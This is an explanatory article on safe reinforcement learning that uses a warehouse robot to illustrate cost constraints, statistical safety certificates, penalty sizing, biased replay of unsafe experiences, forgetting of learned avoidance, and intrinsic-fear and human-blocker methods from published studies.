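# Learned avoidance of unsafe experiences and statistical safety certificates in reinforcement learning

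## Reinforcement learning, violations and what a safety certificate says

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many trials it shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Engineers use this method to train robots, game-playing programs and chatbots.

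Learning by trial and error is a problem when the errors can hurt someone. An agent that loses reward for a dangerous outcome usually learns to avoid the actions that led to it, which is called learned avoidance. Researchers working closer to statistics study how test results can support a numerical limit on how often a trained agent will do harm. A safety certificate is such a limit, stated together with its conditions.

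### A robot in a warehouse

Suppose a warehouse robot carries boxes from the shelves to a packing station, through aisles where people also walk, and must not hit anyone. The robot bases its decisions on the state, which describes its position and speed, its load, where nearby people are and which way they are heading. Its actions are to speed up, hold speed, brake or turn. The designers set the rewards, say 10 for delivering a box and −100 for hitting a person. An episode is one delivery run, which ends at the packing station or at a collision.

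The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) define it as a probability distribution over actions for each state, so in a given state the robot may brake with 90% probability and hold its speed with 10% probability. A policy is fixed when learning no longer changes it.

Many agents choose by means of action values, also known as Q-values. An action value is the agent's estimate of the total future reward that follows an action in a given state. The quantity it estimates is

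Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting from state s with action a,

where E is the average over all the ways the run might go, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the robot nears a blind corner, 20 time steps from the packing station, with γ = 0.99. If it holds its speed and nobody is there, the run has a value of 10 × 0.99²⁰, or about 8.18. Braking adds three time steps and lowers the value to 7.94. If there is a 2% chance that someone is behind the corner and the robot hits them at once, the value of holding speed falls to 0.98 × 8.18 − 0.02 × 100, or about 6.02, and an agent that takes the action with the higher value will brake. But if the chance is 0.2%, holding speed has a value of 7.96, and the agent holds its speed. This choice is correct under those rewards, because saving three time steps outweighs a 1-in-500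 chance of a collision.

If there were only a few states, the agent could store its values in a table. In a warehouse, positions and speeds change continuously, so the robot will hardly ever meet exactly the same state twice. A neural network therefore usually replaces the table. It takes a state and an action and outputs a value, and training adjusts its parameters. Gammelli and colleagues point out that the network can generalise to states the agent never visited. For example, a collision at one corner can make the robot slow down at another. But because the same parameters are used for all states, later training on something else may overwrite what the robot learned from the collision, which researchers call forgetting.

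Many agents also learn from the same experience more than once. A replay buffer stores past transitions (a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state), and the algorithm draws a random batch from it at each training step. The usual reason, given in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), is that random draws break the correlation between consecutive experiences and so stabilise training. A recorded collision can therefore keep affecting the values for as long as it stays in the buffer. But policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, use short stretches of experience immediately and then discard them, according to *A Reference Architecture of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks* (2026).

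### A budget for cost

The blind corner shows the trouble with folding collisions into the reward: enough fast deliveries can pay for one. The standard remedy is to keep a separate account. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of states, actions and rewards, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a cost c to each step and a budget d for the whole episode. The task is then to

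maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d.

*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) adds up the costs of a finite episode without discounting them, as this section does; other authors discount costs like rewards. The designers choose what counts as a cost. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that it may be a yes-or-no signal for an unsafe state or a quantity that depends on the distance to the limit. In the warehouse example, each second that the robot moves within a metre of a person costs 1, a contact costs 30, and the budget is 1 per run.

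Most researchers use this formulation, largely because it is convenient. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing a safety constraint, and expected total cost has by far the most algorithms. An expected cost has the same mathematical form as an expected reward, so an algorithm can subtract a weighted cost from the reward and maximise the result as usual, adjusting the weight until the policy meets the budget.

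### Three meanings of "safe"

The constraint above limits an average, and in much of the literature "safe" means only that a policy meets such a constraint. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), for example, calls any policy safe if its expected cost is below the threshold. A stricter meaning limits the probability of a violation. A violation is an event defined in advance as unsafe, here contact with a person, and the violation probability is the chance that an episode contains at least one. The strictest meaning is that no violation ever happens. Three imaginary policies show how much these meanings can differ.

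| Policy | What happens | Average cost per run | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing | 97 runs in 100 cost nothing; 3 contain a contact | 0.9 | 3% |
| Squeezing past | Every run has 0.9 seconds too close to someone; contact never happens | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cautious | 1 run in 2,000 contains a contact; the rest cost nothing | 0.015 | 0.05% |

All three policies meet the budget of 1, and rushing and squeezing past have the same average. But in a warehouse with 1,000 runs a day, the rushing robot hits about 30 people daily. If the owner requires a violation probability of at most 0.1% per run, rushing exceeds the limit by a factor of 30, while the cautious policy meets it. The cautious policy still hits someone every other day on average, and the chance of at least one contact on any given day is about 39%. Only squeezing past satisfies "no violation ever", although people may object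 to how close the robot comes.

A limit on the average cost does limit the probability of a violation. Wachi and colleagues prove that the chance of entering an unsafe state at least once in an episode cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. By similar reasoning, if each contact costs 30, the chance of a contact is at most the average cost divided by 30. The budget of 1 therefore caps the violation probability at 3.3%. To lower this cap to 0.1%, the owner would have to cut the budget to 0.03, which would rule out squeezing past even though doing so never causes contact.

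Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, measured the effect of replacing a probability limit with an expected-cost budget in a simulated electricity network with one storage battery. They counted a run as a violation if its total line overload exceeded a threshold, and allowed a violation probability of 15%. An expected-cost budget tight enough to guarantee that limit also excluded policies that met it. The best return under this budget was 4.455, slightly below the 4.464 achieved by the best policy under the probability limit itself. The methods differed more in how much data they needed. With 1,500 samples for each state-action pair, the probability-based method returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, while the expected-cost method returned none even with 10,000. The sizes of these differences are specific to one small benchmark, but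 their direction is general, because a budget derived from such an inequality can err only by being too strict.

*Saute RL* (2022) requires the cost constraint to hold with probability 1, meaning no violation ever. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes hard constraints, which a policy must never break, from soft ones, which it must meet on average. Testing alone cannot establish that a policy satisfies a hard constraint. For example, a policy that hits someone once in 10,000 runs has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 test runs without hitting anyone.

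A proof can establish it. Control engineers also speak of safety certificates, but they mean something different from the certificates that come from counting test episodes. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a certificate as a mathematical function that marks out a set of safe states. In one of its examples, a car on a race track, every state in the set lies within the track and the speed limits, and from each state some sequence of controls keeps the car in the set indefinitely. This guarantee has no percentage attached, and it holds to the extent that the equations describe the real car.

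### The parts of a certificate

A statistical safety certificate for the warehouse might read as follows:

> Policy 14 hits a person in at most 0.1% of day-shift delivery runs in Hall 2, with 95% confidence, provided the test runs were sampled independently from that shift's runs and the bumper sensor registered every contact.

The certificate applies only to the policy, event and unit it names. "Policy 14" is one fixed policy, so training it for another night would produce a new policy with no certificate. The event is contact with a person, so the certificate does not cover frightening people or dropping boxes on them. The unit is a delivery run. If it were a day of 1,000 runs, the same cautious policy's violation probability would be 39% instead of 0.05%.

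A violation probability is defined only for a specified population of episodes, meaning the distribution from which each episode is randomly drawn. For example, day-shift runs in Hall 2 and night runs among forklifts are different populations.

The 0.1% is ε (epsilon), the certified upper limit on the probability of a violation in a run of the robot. The 95% confidence corresponds to δ (delta) = 0.05, the allowed chance that the testing procedure gives a false limit. By chance, a tester may draw runs with unusually few violations and certify a policy whose violation probability is above ε. If 200 warehouses used the same procedure with δ = 0.05, up to ten of them on average would hold a false certificate, and the certificates would not show which ones were false.

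The last part of the certificate is its assumptions, here that the draws are independent and the sensor is reliable. They matter as much as the numbers, because if either assumption is false, δ no longer limits the chance of a false certificate.

One of Lu and Yi's algorithms shows one way to obtain such a statement. Once training has produced a candidate policy, the algorithm runs it on fresh episodes, adds a margin to the observed violation frequency, and accepts the policy only if the sum is within the allowed limit. Otherwise it returns "UNRESOLVED", which means that the policy may be too risky or may be too close to the limit for the test to tell. Fresh episodes that are run after the policy is fixed, and used neither to train nor to select it, make up a held-out test. The number of episodes needed for a given ε can be calculated from the binomial distribution.

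### A low value, a good record and a promise

Suppose the robot hit people early in training and has since stopped. Its engineers might say that speeding into the blind corner now has a low action value. That estimate depends on the network's current parameters, so more training may change it. It applies to states that resemble that corner and may be wrong in a state the robot has not met.

They might say instead that the robot rarely hits anyone in training. Benchmarks often report a similar figure, the cost rate, which *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) defines as the sum of all costs divided by the number of interaction steps during training. This figure doesn't measure the final policy's safety, because the policy kept changing during training and some of the agent's actions were exploratory. For example, some agents learn offline, from a fixed set of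 data, without acting at all. Such training is inherently safe, as Wachi and colleagues remark, so the record shows no violations however the resulting policy would behave in a real aisle. Conversely, a guarantee can cover only the end of training. Chow and colleagues observe that the common method of penalising costs yields a safe policy only asymptotically, and guarantees little about the policies along the way.

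Or the engineers might say that the robot's violation probability in deployment (ordinary use after training and testing) is at most ε. Neither a low action value nor a good training record implies this, though both may be reasons to expect the policy to do well in a test.

This raises the questions of whether avoidance learned from violations lasts and what would justify a numerical guarantee about deployment. On the first, Coursey and colleagues say it is unclear whether an agent that keeps learning will reliably remember safety constraints after it has adapted to new conditions. An answer to one question doesn't settle the other. A robot could keep its learned caution permanently and still hit one person in every 2,000 runs. A fixed policy that never experienced a violation could also qualify for a certificate based on its test runs alone.

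## How unsafe experiences lower the value of an action

Suppose the warehouse robot has always taken the blind corner at full speed and has never encountered anyone there. It values holding speed at 8.18 and braking at 7.94, so on the next run it holds its speed and hits someone.

### From one collision to a different choice

The robot stores the collision, with its reward of −100, in the replay buffer. Q-learning, the textbook algorithm for learning action values, then moves the old value part of the way towards the outcome:

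new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · highest action value in the next state).

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the value. A collision ends the episode, so there is no next state and the last bracket is just −100. With α = 0.1, the value of holding speed drops to 0.9 × 8.18 − 0.1 × 100, or about −2.64. Braking still has a value of 7.94, so the robot now brakes.

With α = 0.001, the same collision lowers the value only to 8.07, and the robot still holds its speed. But the algorithm can draw the collision from the buffer again. If we ignore the uneventful runs it draws in between, the third update from the collision lowers the value to 7.86, and the robot brakes.

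The change also lowers values in earlier states, because the update for the step before the corner uses the highest value of any action at the corner. That value has fallen only from 8.18 to 7.94, since the robot can still brake. The robot therefore learns to slow down at the corner but keeps using the aisle.

This caution need not be permanent. If the algorithm samples uniformly from the buffer, each outcome counts as often as it occurred, and *Convergence Results For Q-Learning With Experience Replay* (2021) proves that the values converge to the ordinary optimal ones. If the real chance of a collision is 0.2%, the value of holding speed rises back to 7.96 and the robot speeds up again, but only if it keeps trying the corner at speed. Suppose the collision came on its tenth pass and it has braked ever since. The buffer then contains one collision in ten passes at speed, which keeps the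 value near −2.64, and the robot collects no data that could correct it.

In a neural network, the same penalty can also lower the values of harmless actions. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, trained an agent on four small island maps, where stepping into water brought a penalty and ended the episode. Early penalties lowered the values in all states, including safe ones. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start, so it avoided the water but often failed to reach the goal. A second agent, which also received its distance from the nearest water, gave low values only to the risky cells and learned to reach the goal.

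### How large the penalty must be

Let p be the chance that a risky action causes a violation, L the penalty, and g the extra reward it earns on average over the safe alternative, before any penalty. The risky action's value exceeds the safe one's by g − pL. The agent therefore avoids the risky action only if pL > g, which means L > g/p.

At the blind corner, a 2% chance of a collision makes g about 0.08, so a penalty of 4 would be enough. At 0.2%, g is about 0.23 and the penalty must exceed 113, so a robot with a penalty of 100 holds its speed. At 1 in 100,000, the penalty must exceed about 24,300. No fixed penalty is large enough for every possible p. *The Oversight Game* (2025) guarantees that a finite penalty produces only safe policies under the explicit assumption that every unsafe policy has a violation probability of at least some η, and the required penalty grows as 1/η.

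If each action has one certain result, p is either 0 or 1 and a finite penalty can be enough. The remaining difficulty is delay, because failure may become unavoidable well before it happens, as when a robot is moving too fast to stop before it hits a wall. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) assumes that once failure is unavoidable, it follows within T steps. The paper proves that above some finite penalty, every optimal policy avoids failure wherever it can and does the task as well as any safe policy could. This threshold contains the factor 1/γᵀ, because the agent discounts a penalty that comes T steps later. For T = 20, the factor is 1.2 with γ = 0.99, 8.2 with γ = 0.9 and more than a million with γ = 0.5.

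When some risk is unavoidable, a penalty can at best make the agent minimise it. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) proposes a penalty of (highest reward − lowest reward) × D/C for this purpose. D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, and C is the smallest difference between any two policies in the chance of ending safely. With rewards from −1 to 10, D = 50 and C = 0.1, the penalty is 5,500. Taken literally, C is zero if any two policies are equally safe, so the formula is more useful for showing that long episodes and weak control over the outcome raise the penalty.

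A penalty is also a poor way to aim for a particular violation probability, such as the ε in a certificate. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the best permitted policy takes a risky action 10% of the time. The optimal agent always takes that action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, all mixtures score the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer 10%. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) shows that if the training method also rewards randomness in the policy, as some popular methods do, a large enough penalty makes violations unlikely but does not rule them out.

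A very large penalty can make an agent safer, but it can also worsen the agent's performance and still not prevent every violation. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) compared low and high penalties in two simulated tasks, with ten training runs per method and 1,000 test episodes per run. In the first, a vehicle had to follow a winding path designed to leave its permitted lane. It stayed in the lane throughout 1.8% of episodes with the low penalty and 100% with the high one, but its typical sideways error rose from 0.53 to 1.11 metres. Another method in the study was also 100% safe with an error of 0.53 metres, so the task did not require that much caution. In the second, a quadrotor flew a loop under a height limit, and the high penalty raised the share of safe episodes from 47.3% to 99.9%, which still leaves about ten unsafe episodes in 10,000.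 Large penalties can also make training updates noisier (*CSPO*, 2026).

Some common training settings shrink a penalty before it can affect the values. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) clips all rewards to between −1 and 1 for stability. A delivery would then earn 1 and a collision −1, and the robot would take the corner at speed even with a 1% chance of a collision. Huber loss, a training objective that limits the influence of each large error, can have a stronger effect. According to a calculation in *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay* (Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof, 2026), a 1% chance of a reward of 100, which should raise a value by 1, raises it by only 0.0101 under one common setting. By symmetry, the effect of an equally rare penalty of 100 would shrink by the same factor.

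A penalty can even encourage violations. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) analyses a training scheme in which a worse violation makes the episode more likely to end and scales down all rewards accordingly. This scaling also applies to penalties, so a severe violation reduces the penalties meant to discourage it. The remedy was to replace the penalties with positive rewards that a violation could only reduce.

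### Replaying the worst outcomes more often

Avoidance depends on the product pL, so designers can also leave L unchanged and raise the p the learner trains on by showing it more violations than really occur. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) stores unsafe transitions in a separate buffer and draws a fixed share of every training batch from it. Violations become rare as the policy improves, so without this fixed share, the network that predicts danger would train almost entirely on safe examples.

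Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Replay For Safety*, worked out what such biased replay does to the learned values. At each step, their algorithm replays a stored transition with probability v and otherwise acts in the environment. Both kinds of step use the ordinary Q-learning update. The probability of replaying a transition with next state s′ and reward r is

w(s, a, s′, r) = [Var(s, a) / sum of all variances] × [e^(−βr) / Σ e^(−βr′)] × [1 / n].

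Var(s, a) is the variance of the immediate reward after action a in state s, so actions whose rewards vary more receive more replays. The middle factor gives more weight to lower rewards among the distinct rewards r′ seen after that action, and β sets how strongly. The last factor divides the replays evenly among the n next states seen with that reward. With β = 5 and rewards of 100 and −100, the reward of −100 is e¹⁰⁰⁰ times more likely to be replayed. The middle factor does not depend on how often each reward occurred, so a very low reward seen only once can account for nearly all of an action's replays.

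The learner then sees a distorted environment. If q is the real probability of an outcome and W(s, a) is the share of all replays that go to action a in state s, the apparent probability is

[(1 − v) · q(s′, r | s, a) + v · w(s, a, s′, r)] / [(1 − v) + v · W(s, a)].

Szlak and Shamir prove (their Theorem 1) that if the replay probabilities converge and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, the action values converge to the optimal values for this distorted environment. The agent therefore learns the best policy for the distorted environment, which is worse than the real one.

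The formula weights real experience by 1 − v for every action, however often the agent tries it. In the running algorithm, the share m of an action's updates that come from replay also depends on how often the agent tries the action. If a fraction d of the real steps in that state go to that action, then m = vW / (vW + (1 − v)d). Once the agent has almost given up an action, d is small, so m approaches 1 and the action's value drifts towards the worst outcome on record, which can make the agent avoid the action even more.

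### Two grid worlds

Szlak and Shamir's first experiment uses a grid of 4 by 5 cells. Reaching the goal earns 150 and ordinary moves cost 1. Certain moves on the direct route pay +100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4, so their mean is +20. If a share m of the updates for such a move replays only the loss, and we ignore later rewards, the learned mean is

(1 − m) × 20 + m × (−100) = 20 − 120m.

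The learned mean falls below −1, the value of an ordinary move, once m exceeds 21/120 = 0.175. So the preference can reverse even if fewer than one update in five is a replayed loss. The experiment used v = 0.5. Only the volatile moves have variance in reward, so they receive all the replays. If the agent tries all moves equally often, m is at least one half, and the learned mean is −40 or lower.

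Theorem 2 gives the general condition. Without later rewards, action a loses first place to action b if

Q₀(a) − Q₀(b) < v · (mean reward of a − worst reward of a),

where Q₀ is the value without replay. In the grid this is 21 < 120v, the same threshold with m = v. The full condition has two more terms. One measures how far replay has lowered the values of the states that follow, and the other how much worse the states after the worst reward are than the average next state. An action whose worst result is still good keeps its place: if a move paid either 10 or 200, replaying the 10s would never bring it below −1. The theorem applies only when one action in one state accounts for nearly all the reward variance in the environment. The first grid has several such moves, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.

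After 50,000 episodes, the agent trained with ordinary Q-learning took the direct route through the volatile moves, while the agent with biased replay went around them. The second grid, of 4 by 6 cells, has a cliff along one side. The reward is −12 for a fall, 10 for reaching the goal and −1 for any other move. One move in ten fails and sends the agent in a random direction. The agent trained with ordinary Q-learning walked along the edge, while the one with biased replay kept further away. Szlak and Shamir show these policies as arrows on a map and report no violation rates, so the experiments do not establish how much safer the detours are.

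Two older methods, tested on the same grids, each failed on one of them. A risk-sensitive algorithm by Mihatsch and Neuneier gives bad surprises more weight than good ones in each update. It found the safe route in the first grid, but at the cliff it either walked along the edge or jumped off at once, whatever the weighting. Gaskett's worst-case method evaluates each policy by its worst possible path. It kept away from the cliff but failed in the first grid, where moves always lead to the intended cell and only the rewards vary.

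A milder worst-case objective closely resembles biased replay. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) replaces the expected value of the next state with a weighted average, which gives weight 1 − R to that expected value and weight R to the value of the worst state in the whole environment. Even an action that could never lead to that state therefore loses value. Biased replay uses the worst outcome recorded for each action, so it can single out actions that have gone badly. For another kind of worst-case objective, *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that resampling ordinary next states can reproduce the worst-case distribution exactly. The bias then prepares the agent for an environment that is worse than the observed one by a stated amount.

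### What convergence requires

Theorem 1 assumes a finite table of states and actions. It also assumes that in every state the agent keeps returning to, it tries each action infinitely often, including the unsafe ones. The agent may explore less and less, but it can never stop exploring. In a simulated grid this only uses computing time, but a robot learning in a real warehouse under this condition would keep hitting people, though less and less often.

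The proof relies on a table in which each entry can change without affecting the others, so it does not carry over to neural networks. Lipton and colleagues found that oversampling catastrophes did not help a deep network.

### Why biased samples misstate violation rates

With m = 0.5, the volatile move in the first grid has a learned mean of −40. Because the move pays either +100 or −100, this mean would imply that it fails 70% of the time, but its true failure rate is 40%. Counting the training samples would give the same wrong answer, because 70% of them are losses.

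The error can be much larger for rare events. Suppose 1% of the robot's recorded transitions are unsafe, but designers fill half of every batch with them and train a network to predict the probability of danger. This oversampling multiplies the odds of danger by 99, so the network would learn to predict a 50% risk in a situation where the real risk is 1%. That prediction may be useful for choosing cautious actions, but it isn't an accurate estimate of how often the robot will hit someone.

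Importance weights can correct the bias by multiplying each sample's update by the ratio of its real frequency to its sampling frequency. In the example, losses get a weight of 0.4/0.7, or 0.57, and gains get a weight of 0.6/0.3, or 2. The weighted mean is 0.7 × 0.57 × (−100) + 0.3 × 2 × 100, which is +20 again. But at +20 the agent ranks the volatile move above the safe one, so the correction also removes the avoidance the bias was meant to create. Designers who want both extra caution and a correct rate need two separate estimates.

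Many agents use a partial correction. Schaul and colleagues replay the most surprising transitions more often, whether good or bad, and raise the weights to a power β (unrelated to the β above) that reaches 1, the full correction, only at the end of training. In one test of the remaining bias by Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof, a safe action always gives a reward of 2 and a risky one gives 100 with a 1% chance, an average of 1. Prioritised replay draws the rare rewards of 100 too often, so the agent overestimates the value of the risky action. All the agents eventually learned to choose the safe action, but the average return over training was 1.59 with prioritised replay and 1.97 with uniform replay.

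Rare losses can do more damage. In five small video games, Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof occasionally subtracted 30 from a positive reward during training and slightly raised the other positive rewards to keep the average the same. In a game called Freeway, the average score over training was 49.1 with uniform replay and 1.8 with prioritised replay. With prioritised replay, the score rose to 38.6 when they still used priorities to choose which situations to replay but drew the outcomes within each group of similar situations at their recorded frequencies.

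Schaul and colleagues divide each weight by the largest in its batch to keep training stable, but Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof point out that this generally changes the expected update again, even with full weights. With a batch of one, every weight becomes 1 and the correction disappears. Analysts also use importance weights to reweight offline data towards a different policy, but here a full correction recovers only the frequencies in the replay buffer, which the robot filled under many earlier versions of its policy.

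## How learned avoidance fades when training continues

Once the robot learns to brake at the blind corner, it stops having collisions there, and fewer of them remain in its training data. Suppose its replay buffer holds the latest million transitions and a delivery run takes 200 steps. At 1,000 runs a day, the robot records 200,000 transitions daily, so the last collision drops out of the buffer after five days. After that, nothing in the data shows that holding speed at this corner is dangerous.

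Whether the low value of −2.64 survives depends on how the agent stores it. In a table, the entry for holding speed stays at −2.64 for as long as the robot brakes at the corner. In a neural network, updates for other states can change it. If an update corrects an error e in the value of action a′ in state s′, then for a small learning rate α

change in Q(s, a) ≈ α · e · ∇Q(s, a) · ∇Q(s′, a′),

where ∇Q lists how strongly a value depends on each parameter. For two different entries of a table, the product of these lists is zero. For two outputs of a network, it usually isn't. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) uses the word churn for such changes in states outside the training batch.

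Avoidance can vanish completely in a toy network with four parameters. Each parameter is the value of holding speed at one of four open crossings, where the robot can see people coming. The value of holding speed at the blind corner is the average of the four. All four parameters start at 8.18, and repeated updates from the collision lower them to −2.64. The robot then occasionally holds speed at the open crossings and meets nobody, which raises each parameter back to 8.18. The average rises with them, so the robot holds speed at the blind corner again, although it had not tried this since the collision.

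If the network also had a fifth parameter, added to the average and used only at the corner, that parameter would account for four fifths of the drop. The corner's value would then recover only to −0.48, and the robot would keep braking. Real networks mix shared and specialised parameters, and it is hard to predict which will hold the effect of a penalty.

A bigger buffer keeps the collision available for longer, but the collision still becomes a smaller share of the data. If the robot kept every transition, it would have six million after 30 days, and a random batch of 32 would include the collision about once in 187,500 updates. A network whose parameters are frozen cannot lose the learned value.

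*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of the buffer in a simulated parking task. Agents learned to park in spaces at four different angles, one after another, with 500,000 training steps for each. The soft actor-critic algorithm had a buffer of a million transitions. Its success at the first angle began to fall around step 1.25 million, when only a quarter of the buffer still came from that angle. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method with no replay buffer, lost the skill soon after the first change of angle. When the angles alternated at random, both algorithms did about as well as when they trained on each angle separately, so the networks had enough capacity for all four. A failure could be a crash or a timeout, so the study's success rates do not show how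 often forgetting caused crashes.

### Falling off the same hill

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first version 2016) gave the first clear account of this loop for unsafe outcomes. The paper introduces a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to show it. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves about 0.01 left or right each turn, with some random noise. The reward per turn equals the position, so higher positions earn more, but a player who goes past 1 falls off and the episode ends. A good policy climbs and turns back before the edge.

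A deep Q-network (DQN), which combines Q-learning with a neural network and a replay buffer, soon found a good policy, but with more training it switched to always moving right. An agent that does this from the middle of the hill earns about 37.5 before falling after about 50 turns. An agent that stays near 0.9 earns as much every 42 turns and can continue indefinitely. In Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the DQN's failure rate also leveled off above zero.

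The remedy of Lipton and colleagues, intrinsic fear, adds a second network, the fear model F, which predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within k steps. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the algorithm puts the preceding k states into a danger buffer and keeps them there. This takes little memory because catastrophes are rare. States from further back go into a safe buffer, and each training batch for F contains equal numbers from the two. The action values then train towards

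ordinary target − λ · F(s′),

where s′ is the next state and λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty.

The action values can still drift under this scheme. But if the agent drifts back towards the edge, it receives penalties several steps before it falls, so it can relearn caution from a near miss. This works only if the warning comes early enough. In Cart-Pole, some agents trained with a small k survived for millions of steps, while others failed often. In the bad runs, the fear model flagged danger only in the last five moves, when the agent could no longer save the pole. Lipton and colleagues therefore set k to 20.

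In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. The method also far outperformed the plain DQN in Cart-Pole. Results were more mixed in three Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the agent with intrinsic fear scored higher and died less often than the plain DQN. In Freeway, it learned to cross the road, while the plain DQN scored nothing in the time allowed. In Seaquest, it scored higher but its catastrophe rate hardly changed. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have accepted deaths in exchange for points.

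### What the theorem implies about danger

Their Theorem 1 limits how much reward the agent can lose because of the added penalty. Let R(π) be the average reward per step under a policy π, with rewards between 0 and 1, and let D(π) be the share of steps spent in the danger zone. Let π* be the best policy without the penalty and π̃ the best policy with it. If D(π*) is at most ε (here a share of steps, unrelated to the ε of a certificate), then R(π̃) is at least R(π*) − λε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, for example, the agent loses at most 0.005 in average reward per step.

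The proof also implies something about danger, which the theorem does not state. Since π̃ is the best policy with the penalty,

R(π̃) − λD(π̃) ≥ R(π*) − λD(π*).

But R(π*) is at least as large as R(π̃), because π* is the best policy without the penalty. The inequality can then hold only if D(π̃) ≤ D(π*), which means the agent with intrinsic fear spends no more time in the danger zone than the ordinary optimal agent.

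This holds only for an exact optimum and a detector that outputs 1 everywhere in the danger zone and 0 elsewhere, and a DQN that is still learning has neither. The inequality also concerns only the number of steps in the danger zone, so a policy could spend as little time there as π* and still fall more often. If the best way to score regularly takes the agent into danger, as may be the case in Seaquest, the agent can keep doing so without violating the inequality. A second theorem in the paper allows for errors in the fear model, but it again limits only the lost reward.

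### Danger buffers since then

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* keeps unsafe transitions in a separate buffer, which serves the same purpose as Lipton and colleagues' danger buffer. This buffer supplies 80% of each batch used to train a simulated walking robot's danger predictor, even when the robot has almost stopped falling. The resulting system withstood pushes and uneven ground better than the other methods in the study. The experiments varied the prediction horizon and the predictor's inputs but did not compare separate buffers with a single mixed one, so how much the separate buffer contributed is unknown.

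For algorithms that learn only from current experience, Mani and colleagues train their estimates of the distance to danger on a separate buffer that discards samples from older policies. The estimates then fit the current policy better, but the early accidents disappear from the data.

Even a complete record of accidents can lack data near the boundary of what is safe. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a safety predictor that learns from a cautious policy's data and must later judge another policy's riskier actions, which were rare in its training data. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) don't rely on the agent's own accidents. Designers supply a few example sequences that lead to danger, and the agent receives a penalty when its recent observations resemble them. The examples remain available when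 the agent becomes careful, but they cover only the dangers the designers thought of.

### Pong with learning switched off

Lipton and colleagues showed that catastrophes recur during training. This could happen because learned avoidance fades or because the agent occasionally chooses random actions. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) separated the two explanations in the video game Pong. They counted it as a catastrophe when the agent's paddle came close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the real game and easy to recognise.

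In their scheme, a person watches the agent for about the first four hours and blocks every catastrophic action before it takes effect. The agent also receives a penalty for each blocked action. A second network, the Blocker, learns to imitate the person's decisions and then takes over permanently. The Blocker stopped all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders but missed some in Road Runner, where they were more varied.

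For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained an agent that received the penalties but had no Blocker after the first phase. The Pong penalty exceeded the highest total reward the agent could earn in an episode, so it could never gain by causing a catastrophe. The agent soon caused far fewer catastrophes, but the rate levelled off above zero.

To find out why, they returned to the agent with the Blocker and counted how often it attempted a catastrophic action. They tested it with learning on and off, using both a stochastic policy, which draws each action at random according to its probabilities, and a deterministic policy, which always takes the most probable action.

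| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic policy | 0.012 (standard error 0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Deterministic policy | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 |

The attempts seem to come mainly from parameter updates rather than random choices. While learning continued, the deterministic policy made more than six times as many attempts as the stochastic one, whereas it should have made fewer if random choices were the main cause. Switching learning off reduced the rate for both policies. The network's probabilities also support this explanation, since the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3 after the agent had mastered the game.

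The experiment shows that continued learning brought the attempts back, but it doesn't establish which feature of learning was responsible. The algorithm, A3C, is a policy-gradient method with no replay buffer, so the experiment doesn't directly test the effect of old collisions dropping out of a buffer. Saunders and colleagues also didn't continue learning while replaying past catastrophes, which could have separated the lack of such examples from general instability in training. The frozen policy's zero attempts were measured over a limited number of episodes in one game, so they don't prove that it would never attempt a catastrophe.

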